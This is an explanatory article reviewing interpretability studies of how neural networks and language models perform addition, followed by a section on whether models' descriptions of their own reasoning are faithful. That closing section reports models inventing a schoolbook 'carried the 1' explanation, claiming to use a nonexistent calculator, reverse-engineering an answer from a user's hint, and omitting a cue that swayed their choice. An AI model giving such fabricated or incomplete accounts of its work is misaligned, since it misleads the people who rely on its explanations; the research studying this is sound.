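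An experimenter can therefore tell the methods apart by the scores behind the answers. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. This ratio is near 0 if the score depends only on a − b, as it should with the pizza method. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

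The researchers also nudged each input separately. If a network only averages the two points, moving either one should affect the scores in the same way. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The two effects were 99 per cent similar in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent similar in the ordinary one.

In a third test, the team kept only some of each network's circles. With one circle, the network with fixed attention got 33 per cent of sums right and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91 per cent, while the ordinary network with three still got every sum right.

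When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other. But only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks used circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

### One algorithm or two?

Later work has challenged the idea that the clock and the pizza are distinct algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at all the neurons for one circle together. In both networks, the inputs to those neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which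 had been thought to distinguish the pizza from the clock.

The same held across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. The two original networks did differ on the 2023 tests, so the disagreement is about whether that difference means they use separate algorithms.

Networks designed to keep the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their vectors, differed more from the others. Their first layer held both positions separately, and the strength of its response hardly depended on a − b. The team still sees all these networks as one family of solutions, because flattening the four-dimensional shape in the side-by-side networks (a torus) gives the pizza's disc.

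In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about combining remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, each fact leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. Similarly, each circle in the networks narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the circles together single out one. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough size and a last digit on a similar principle.

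On that view, whether the networks share a method depends on the level of description. Even so, a network that memorises a table of answers and one that computes them by rotation differ at every level beyond the answers.

The basic finding of Nanda and colleagues has held up better than the details of the middle step. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as robust across studies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that does the sums with images.

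Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained 20 networks in each of five conditions, and removing the periodic components cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every one.

Their experiment is also a newer example of correct answers with different internals. Each network learned arithmetic in two invented languages, which had separate symbols for the same 113 numbers. When it learned only addition, it was at least 98 per cent accurate in both languages, but its internal states for the same answer in the two languages were unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.015 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When the network also had to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843.

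Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to what the tasks leave undetermined. Doubling every number in one language keeps all the sums true, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so correct addition doesn't determine which symbols correspond. Doubling does not preserve order, though, because mod 113 it turns 57 into 1 and 3 into 6. When the networks later learned a new property in one language, it carried over to the other much better if the internal states matched.

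### The same skull from two networks

Networks that give the same answers in modular addition can still differ in their scores. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) instead compared networks whose outputs are effectively identical for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. The activity of each neuron can also be drawn as a picture.

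The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors picked one or more parents from 15 images, and the software mutated the parents' networks to make the next generation. One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard training method in deep learning, to train a second network to reproduce the skull. This network had the same architecture but started from random weights.

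In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the neurons show a patchwork of unrelated patterns, and the two halves of the image become symmetrical only in the final layer.

The researchers next varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. In the evolved network, changing one weight altered how far the mouth opened and changing another made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues published a selection of examples, which they say they chose to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and they released the full set. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images.

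They call the copy's condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do what one piece could, such as drawing each half of the face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce networks like this. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the skull result in general terms, saying that two networks can match on everything one observes and still respond differently to intervention.

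One objection is that the copy might be orderly in a way the researchers did not think to look for. That has happened with a network trained on modular multiplication, which had seemed to use a messier method than networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to analysing the network with the wrong mathematical tool. The network replaces each number by an exponent and then adds the exponents. Mod 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis in those terms showed a structure as clean as the one for addition. Kumar and colleagues checked for hidden order by looking at the copy in other coordinates and changing its weights along random directions. The copy still fell into disorder, while the evolved skull did not.

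The cause of this difference is less certain. The evolved skull inherited its symmetry from ancestors that were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, whereas the copy had to learn symmetry along with everything else. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which the evolutionary software had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

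### How far this carries over to language models

One pair of networks that give the same answers by different methods is enough to refute the claim that correct behaviour determines the mechanism, but it gives no estimate of how often large models reach human-like answers by unusual methods. The networks here each learned one small task, or a few related ones, from correct outputs alone, while a language model learns from human text that sometimes includes the steps behind an answer. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls instead of one would lead a network to represent symmetry properly.

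Kumar and colleagues offer little evidence that language models are fractured, and most of it is behavioural. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals. GPT-4 gets both right. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have a single procedure for adding, or may still have separate procedures that now cover more cases.

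Gradient descent can produce a single mechanism that a network reuses across different forms of a problem. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular sums in which either number could be replaced by a variable defined earlier, as in "b = 17, b + 19". The network used the same component for the addition whether the numbers appeared directly or through variables, and that component alone got 99.94 per cent of the sums right. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, on a task that rewards reuse.

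Some large language models also represent numbers on a related curve, a helix, but a similar shape doesn't show that they add by the same steps.

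## Intervention experiments on arithmetic in open models

Several teams have run similar experiments on open-weight language models, such as Meta's Llama 3 models, and proposed different accounts of how the models add. In one account, thousands of neurons each follow a simple rule. In another, the model stores numbers on a spiral and rotates them. In a third, a carry signal varies smoothly and sometimes crosses a threshold.

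Most of the experiments use activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and copies the activity of one component from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts towards 38, that component affects the answer. Ablation, a simpler intervention, sets a component to zero or to its average activity and measures how much the model's performance drops. Unlike probes, both methods give causal evidence.

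### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The prompts were bare problems with numbers up to 300. Every answer fitted into a single token, so the model had to produce it in one forward pass.

In Llama3-8B, patching showed that few attention heads matter for arithmetic. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign, one item each. The MLP layers from layer 16 onwards then compute the answer at that position. A probe could not read the answer accurately before layer 16.

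To measure how much of the behaviour this circuit explains, the team set every component outside it to its average activity and measured the logit of the correct answer, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. They call the result faithfulness, a term unrelated here to the faithfulness of a chain of thought. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component averaged out. Six attention heads and the MLP layers scored 0.97 for addition, and the average over the four basic operations was 0.96. The score depends on how close the correct answer's logit is to the highest logit, so 0.97 does not mean that the circuit gets 97 per cent of sums right.

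The team then examined the neurons in the late MLP layers. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent, was enough for a high score, which amounts to 3,200 neurons per operation. One of them, neuron 12439 in layer 24, is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of numbers in that range. This helps the model answer 158 to "226 − 68 =", but it also raises the logits of 157 and 159. Other neurons respond when a number leaves remainder 2 after division by 5, when the first number is below 50, or when the tens digit of the answer is 6.

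Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of such patterns by eye and wrote a program to match neurons to them. The program counted a match if the pattern fitted at least 60 per cent of the problems that most strongly activated the neuron. By that rule, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons implement at least one heuristic.

Two ablation experiments tested whether accuracy depends on the heuristics. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic cut accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fit its pattern, and by less on other problems. The team then took one problem at a time and found that removing neurons whose patterns fit it reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

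Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each make the right answer a little more likely, rather than with a general algorithm or a memorised table. The ablations are stronger evidence that the rules matter than that they form an unordered bag. Nikankin and colleagues also found that neurons responding to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer, so some steps have to come before others.

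### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began by studying how models store numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively.

In GPT-J, the vectors for successive numbers have components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as well as one that rises almost in a straight line. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined one line with several circles, which they call a generalised helix:

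h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the model's vector for the number a, and C is a matrix that the researchers fit to the data. T is the period, the number of steps in one full turn of a circle. Nine values therefore describe each number, one for its position on the line and two for its coordinates on each of four circles.

On this account, the model adds by rotation, as Nanda and colleagues' small network did. For 36 + 59, the four circles would give:

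| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

Using the circle of 100 alone, a model could easily produce 94 or 96 instead of 95, but the smaller circles rule those out, as the extra circles do in the small network. A line alone would be even less accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated that adding positions along GPT-J's number line would get fewer than 20 per cent of totals below 100 right, while the model gets over 80 per cent.

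Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activity at that number with the value the formula gives for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21. Inserting the model's real activity for the right number raised it by 8.34. A nine-dimensional summary chosen by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. Erasing the helix from the activity did roughly as much damage as erasing all the activity at that layer.

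They also found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of the two numbers to the last token position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and later MLP layers use it to produce the answer.

The evidence is weakest for the rotation itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the models take in helices for the two numbers and produce a helix for the total, but they could not isolate the step in between. The helix for the total also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they think Llama probably uses additional methods.

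Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were too low by exactly ten and 27.9 per cent were too high by ten. The model's final scores tend to repeat every ten numbers, so the answers ten above and ten below the correct one also score well. Forgotten carries don't seem to explain the low answers, because the units added up to ten or more no more often in those sums than in the model's other mistakes. A model that combines an accurate last digit with a rough idea of size, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, would be prone to the same errors.

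### Similar curves from different training

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every model they examined. The models ranged from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and included non-transformers and older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. So the periods alone don't show that a model can do arithmetic.

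Fu and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test by checking whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its vector. They trained networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. For the remainder after division by 10, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had a larger period-10 component.

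They then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The periods remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Whether a classifier can read the remainders therefore depends on the context in which numbers appear. This is causal evidence about what a model learns from training, but it doesn't show how the model uses what it learned.

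### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Earlier research had found that the model arranges the twelve months on a circle, so one might expect it to move six steps round that circle instead, as a small network trained on modular addition would.

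Their best evidence comes from patching between two kinds of question. They used an optimisation procedure to find the small part of the model's activity that holds the answer, then copied that part from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model answered "February". This kind of patch worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

Copying in the other direction made the model answer a plain sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both answers as successes, the intervention worked in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never made the model name a month. It also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. When the model named the wrong month, the copied activity still gave the correct total in 63 per cent of tests. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month.

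The addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86 per cent. The neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are all among these 28, except for one used for hours.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. One of the two period-2 neurons is active when the model adds an even and an odd number, and the other when it adds two even numbers. Switching off both neurons made the model give more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

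Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. To change the answer by altering only the circles, they had to make the change about ten times as strong as normal activity, which suggests that later layers also draw on something else. The study covers one model and only questions that go forward in time.

The two steps resemble how most people would add hours on a clock. In this respect, a large model trained on human text looks more human than a small network trained only on modular sums. The addition itself is different, because people don't add by working out separate remainders for 2, 5 and 10.

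### The same sum in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the neurons that models use for bare sums are also used for word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the neurons by their effect in each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

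On addition and subtraction, the model performed close to normally when the researchers kept a few hundred shared neurons per layer and replaced the activations of the other late MLP neurons with their averages. Performance dropped quickly when they removed the shared neurons, but only slightly when they removed the same number at random. They left the earlier layers and all the attention heads intact, so the result covers only the last part of the computation.

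Naganna and colleagues also found problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activity of the shared neurons from the correct run into the failed one repaired over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state, not from separate circuits. However, the activity of these late neurons may already contain the answer, in which case copying it would repair the output wherever the fault began. The experiment is better evidence that late neurons represent answers in a common way across formats.

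A neuron shared between formats also doesn't necessarily do the same job in each. Only 53.9 per cent of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. The average for the four operations was 30.6 per cent, although partial overlap was much more common.

### A carry that slips

All the sums so far had answers that fitted into one token. A model normally writes a longer answer from left to right, so it has to compute the carry into a column before it has written any of the columns that produce that carry. A person adding on paper avoids this problem by starting on the right.

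In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied addition in Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. When they mapped its final-layer activity, the points formed ten clusters, one for each possible next digit. Each cluster split further according to whether the carry was 0, 1 or 2. Most points for wrong digits lay in the gaps between clusters, and most wrong digits were off by one.

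Their explanation is that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and the carry makes 6, so the answer is 651.

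Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise. An error happens when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

In this formula, δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the typical size of the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The model should make most of its errors when Φ is close to a whole number and almost none when δ is near 0.5. The errors followed this pattern, and the best-fitting curve, with σ at about 0.05, explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

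With noise of that size, 1.51 is safe. But in 123 + 241 + 334, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 8, so Φ is 0.98 and an error of 0.02 would turn the correct 698 into 798. By the formula, the chance of that is about one in three. The noise estimate comes from ten-digit numbers, so short sums may well be easier than this suggests.

Probes on the final layer could often read the correct digit even when the model was about to write a different one. Using two of them together, one for the column total and one for the carry potential, to override inconsistent digits raised accuracy per digit from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. In a related test, digits calculated from the two probes were right 86.7 per cent of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5 per cent, so the carry was the less reliable part.

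Wen and colleagues also moved the final-layer activity along a line from the cluster for 4 towards the cluster for 5, among cases with the same column total. Wrong answers flipped after smaller pushes than securely correct ones, which confirms that the errors lie near a boundary. But the output comes straight from the final layer, so a large enough push towards the cluster for 5 was always likely to produce a 5. The experiment doesn't show how earlier layers estimate the carry, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't located the full circuit.

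*Tokenization counts* (2024) found similar errors in addition when numbers reach the model in groups of three digits. With one way of grouping the digits, 24 of 25 wrong answers were off by one, and with another, 53 of 56 were. The error was nearly always in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next, unwritten token would arrive. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines close carries, which are places where a carry only just happens or only just fails to. For some models but not others, the mistakes fit a pattern in which each close carry has the same independent chance of failure. If that chance were 10 per cent, a model would get through ten close carries without a mistake about 35 per cent of the time.

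These error patterns are compatible with a smooth, noisy carry, but they don't prove it, because a model that used only the next column to compute the carry would also fail when Φ is near a whole number. For example, 130 + 241 + 131 and 134 + 224 + 144 both equal 502 and both have Φ = 1.02 for the hundreds column. In the first sum the tens digits add up to 10, which settles the carry. In the second they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. If noise in Φ causes the errors, the two sums should be equally hard. If the model uses only the next column, only the second should be hard. Wen and colleagues' error curve depends only on Φ, so it pools the two cases.

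### Where the accounts agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to totals with remainder 2 after division by 5 implements one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and it also responds to one position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with period 5. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B connect the two descriptions most directly, because each one looks like a simple rule and the neurons in a group together identify the right position on a circle.

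| Account | Main models | What interventions show | Shown only by reading out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons (Nikankin and colleagues) | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Removing neurons that fit a problem ruins the answer | Which layer first holds the answer |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Inserting or erasing the helix changes the answer | Rotation, which is inferred from the helices before and after |
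| Periods in many models (Fu and colleagues) | GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and small test models | Changing the training text changes which remainders are readable | Nothing about how a model adds |
| Sum first, then month (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Totals transfer between plain sums and months, and 28 neurons matter | The month circle in late layers |
| Shared neurons (Naganna and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and 1B | The same late neurons matter for symbols, words and code | Which heuristic each neuron implements |
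| Noisy carry (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Pushing final-layer activity flips digits near a boundary first | Carry potential, column totals and correct digits |

Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but regard them as only part of the mechanism, since many of their neurons respond to ranges of values. Their account of many small, independent contributions is hard to reconcile with the later finding that accuracy falls from 95 to 24 per cent without 28 neurons in a single layer, although the two experiments used different versions of Llama. If thousands of rules contributed separately, losing so few neurons should matter less. A more plausible explanation is that those 28 neurons compute the total and many later ones respond to it. That would be closer to the "graph of heuristics" that Ameisen and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

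The teams also studied different sums. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right when Kantamneni and Tegmark tested it on numbers below 100 with an instruction in the prompt, but only 23 per cent when Nikankin and colleagues tested it on bare sums with numbers up to 300. GPT-J also stores three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so a rotation that works for numbers below 100 may not explain how the model handles larger ones.

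Wen and colleagues' account is the hardest to reconcile with the others. In Qwen3-4B's final layer, the clusters for 0 and 9 are far apart, whereas on a circle of ten they would be neighbours. But Qwen3-4B is a different model with different tokens, and its final layer is where it is about to output a digit. Earlier layers could still use circles. The carry potential resembles the rough-size route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because in both, an approximate quantity has to be combined with exact information about a digit.

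### How far this is from the schoolbook algorithm

None of these studies found a network that follows the schoolbook algorithm. The evidence against that algorithm is fairly good for short sums computed in a single forward pass. The identified components account for most of the behaviour and work on remainders and approximate sizes at the same time. GPT-J's errors also don't follow the carries in the sums.

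The negative result has gaps. Nikankin and colleagues had no category for "the units add up to more than nine", so they would have put any neuron that detected a carry under another label or among the 9 per cent they couldn't classify. They also point out that the algorithms people use require separate digits, while their models process a number such as 226 as one token, and that models with one-digit tokens might work differently.

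Qwen3-4B is such a model, and its method looks the most like the schoolbook one. Its activations contain a column total and a carry, and the digit it writes is usually the last digit of their sum. Naganna and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Baeumel and colleagues whose title says that language models solve arithmetic "digit by digit". The remaining difference is that, according to Wen and colleagues, the model estimates the carry from all the columns to the right together, instead of taking an exact carry from the neighbouring column. But they focused on the final layer, and earlier layers could in principle pass a carry along column by column. A direct test would change the carry in one column partway through the network and see whether the columns to its left also change.

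These experiments also cover only sums that a model does without writing out the steps. A model that writes out a long addition column by column would need the mechanisms described here only for the small sum in each step.

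## What models say about their own computation, tested against the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it could describe this method. They asked for the sum in one word, and the model answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9.

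That is the schoolbook algorithm, and it does give 95, but the network had not used it. When the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same sets of features as when the model was given only the sum, so the chat format does not appear to have changed the model's method.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to calculate and to explain in different ways. People have written many explanations of addition, and a network trained to predict text learns to produce similar ones. Training doesn't show it how to add within a single forward pass. It scores only the answer, and the model developed the parallel paths as a result. In its summary, Anthropic says this may be the reason for the mismatch. If so, nothing checks the explanation against the calculation, and when the model is asked to explain how it got 95, the most likely continuation is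 what a person would say.

The researchers traced how the model produced the token 95, but not how it produced the sentence explaining it, so their account of where the sentence came from is a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the distinction between the simulated character and the predictor, since the Assistant talks like a helpful and numerate person, and such a person could well have carried a one when adding.

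The model could in principle have given a more accurate reply. While it writes its explanation, its attention layers can still draw on activations at earlier positions, including the position where the network worked out 95, so a record of the calculation is available. Researchers can test whether models' statements about themselves ever depend on such records, and the results so far are mixed.

### A square root, a cosine and a hint

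Lindsey and colleagues also traced the same model's chain of thought, the steps it wrote on the way to an answer. The chain of thought was faithful in a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph included features for the square root of 64, and the model used the result, 8, in what it wrote.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It gave a number and said it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making claims without regard to whether they are true. Their method misses much of the model's computation, so they can't rule out some hidden computation. For instance, the model might have favoured values near 1 or −1, where the cosine of a random large number most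 often falls.

The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem with a hint, in which the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, although its written solution went from the cosine to the answer.

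Interventions supported this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The team also changed the hint in both problems. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square root problem, the model still found that the root of 64 is 8, and it reached the right answer every time after some second-guessing.

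The researchers picked these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and they acknowledge that a realistic audit would be harder. They also couldn't explain why the network used the hint, because their method takes attention patterns as given. Still, the cosine is a worse case than the sum, because the calculation Claude 3.5 Haiku described for the cosine appears never to have taken place, while it did calculate 36 + 59 and was wrong only about how.

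### Explanations that leave out a known cause

Researchers can put a known influence, such as a hint, into a prompt, measure how far it shifts the model's answers, and check whether the model mentions it. This requires no access to the network's activations, so they can do it with thousands of questions. Turpin and colleagues established the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which found that a model's chain of thought could consistently omit a feature of the prompt that had demonstrably influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length, and found that these usually did not acknowledge a hint they had used.

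Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied the idea to explanations that a model gives after it has answered. The test used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question twice, once as it stood and once after a sentence reporting that a domain expert had chosen a particular option. The expert's option was always wrong. The effect of the cue is the difference between two rates:

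effect = P(model picks the cued option, with the cue) − P(model picks the same option, without it)

The subtraction matters because the models already picked those wrong options about 22 per cent of the time. Eftekharizadeh then prompted the model to explain why it had chosen its answer, and counted the explanations that attributed the choice to the expert.

| Model | Effect of the cue | Explanations crediting the cue |
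|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | At most 1.8% |

Even the 6.43 per cent for Qwen3-8B overstates how often the model acknowledged the expert as the source of its answer. It mentioned the expert in 3.1 per cent of its explanations when it had followed the expert, and in 16.7 per cent when it had resisted. The other models showed little or no such difference.

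The experiment allowed only 48 tokens for each explanation, enough for a sentence or two, and a longer reply might have mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh searched all 8,464 explanations for mentions that the automatic count had missed and found eight, seven of which had run into the length limit. The models are also small by current standards, and Eftekharizadeh switched off the written reasoning that the Qwen3 models normally do first.

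Eftekharizadeh warns against concluding that the models had no access to the reason for their choice. The sentence about the expert was still in the context when the models wrote their explanations. They might have ignored it or used it without mentioning it, and the text would look the same in both cases.

To separate the two possibilities, Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of the cue's influence inside the networks, and most of the paper is about how easily such signs can be misread. For example, copying activations from the pass that chose the answer into the pass that explains it changed the model's output by 0.194, which could be mistaken for evidence that the explanation uses information about the decision. Copying from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed the output by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations of any kind.

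In Llama-3.2-3B, one direction in the activations predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Erasing it had a small but measurable effect on the start of the explanation. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a second direction in the same way but with scrambled labels, so that it held no real information about the cue. Erasing this second direction had an effect 61 to 76 per cent as large. Only Llama-3.2-1B passed one of the tests, and there the edit along the cue's direction was several times larger than the control edits.

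Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access to the cue is "not established". It could still exist, because the explanation could depend on the cue by a route that nobody tried. The same caution applies to the omissions that Turpin, Chen and their colleagues reported. In the exchange about 36 + 59, by contrast, the model described a step, the carry, for which the researchers found no counterpart in the traced computation.

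### Noticing a planted concept

Some statements that models make about their internal states are accurate, and the best evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher creates the state. Lindsey (2026) did this with concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a vector representing "all caps". He then added that vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 responded that it noticed something unusual, and connected it with loudness or shouting.

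An anecdote like this proves little, because a vector for a concept tends to make a model talk about that concept. Lindsey therefore set four conditions for counting a reply as introspection:

- The description must be accurate. "Carried the 1" fails here.
- It must depend on the state it describes. A model that says it is a transformer is right, but only because it learned the phrase in training.
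- The dependence must run inside the network. A model that reads its own strange replies and infers that a user has manipulated it is doing what any reader of the transcript could do.
- The model must have registered the state as its own before putting it into words. If someone stimulates a network to say "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it has only given in to the stimulus.

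The question's wording is meant to enforce the last two conditions. A model has to say whether it detects anything before it names the concept, so a higher chance of writing the word "ocean" is not enough by itself. Lindsey calls this indirect evidence because he did not locate the internal representation that the fourth condition requires.

He injected vectors for 50 randomly chosen words into nine Claude models. The most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, met the criteria about 20 per cent of the time when he used the best layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network) and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to notice one. As another control, he asked unrelated yes-or-no questions to which the answer was no. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to these more often, so a general tendency to say yes can't account for the result.

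In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean", the model's reply was that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm, so the concept affected the wording even though the model did not report it. Lindsey thinks that many details in the successful replies, such as descriptions of how a thought feels, may be made up. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

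In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally said that it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. It had apparently checked the word against a record of what it was about to say. Claude 3.5 Haiku could, in principle, have used the same kind of record to find out how it reached 95.

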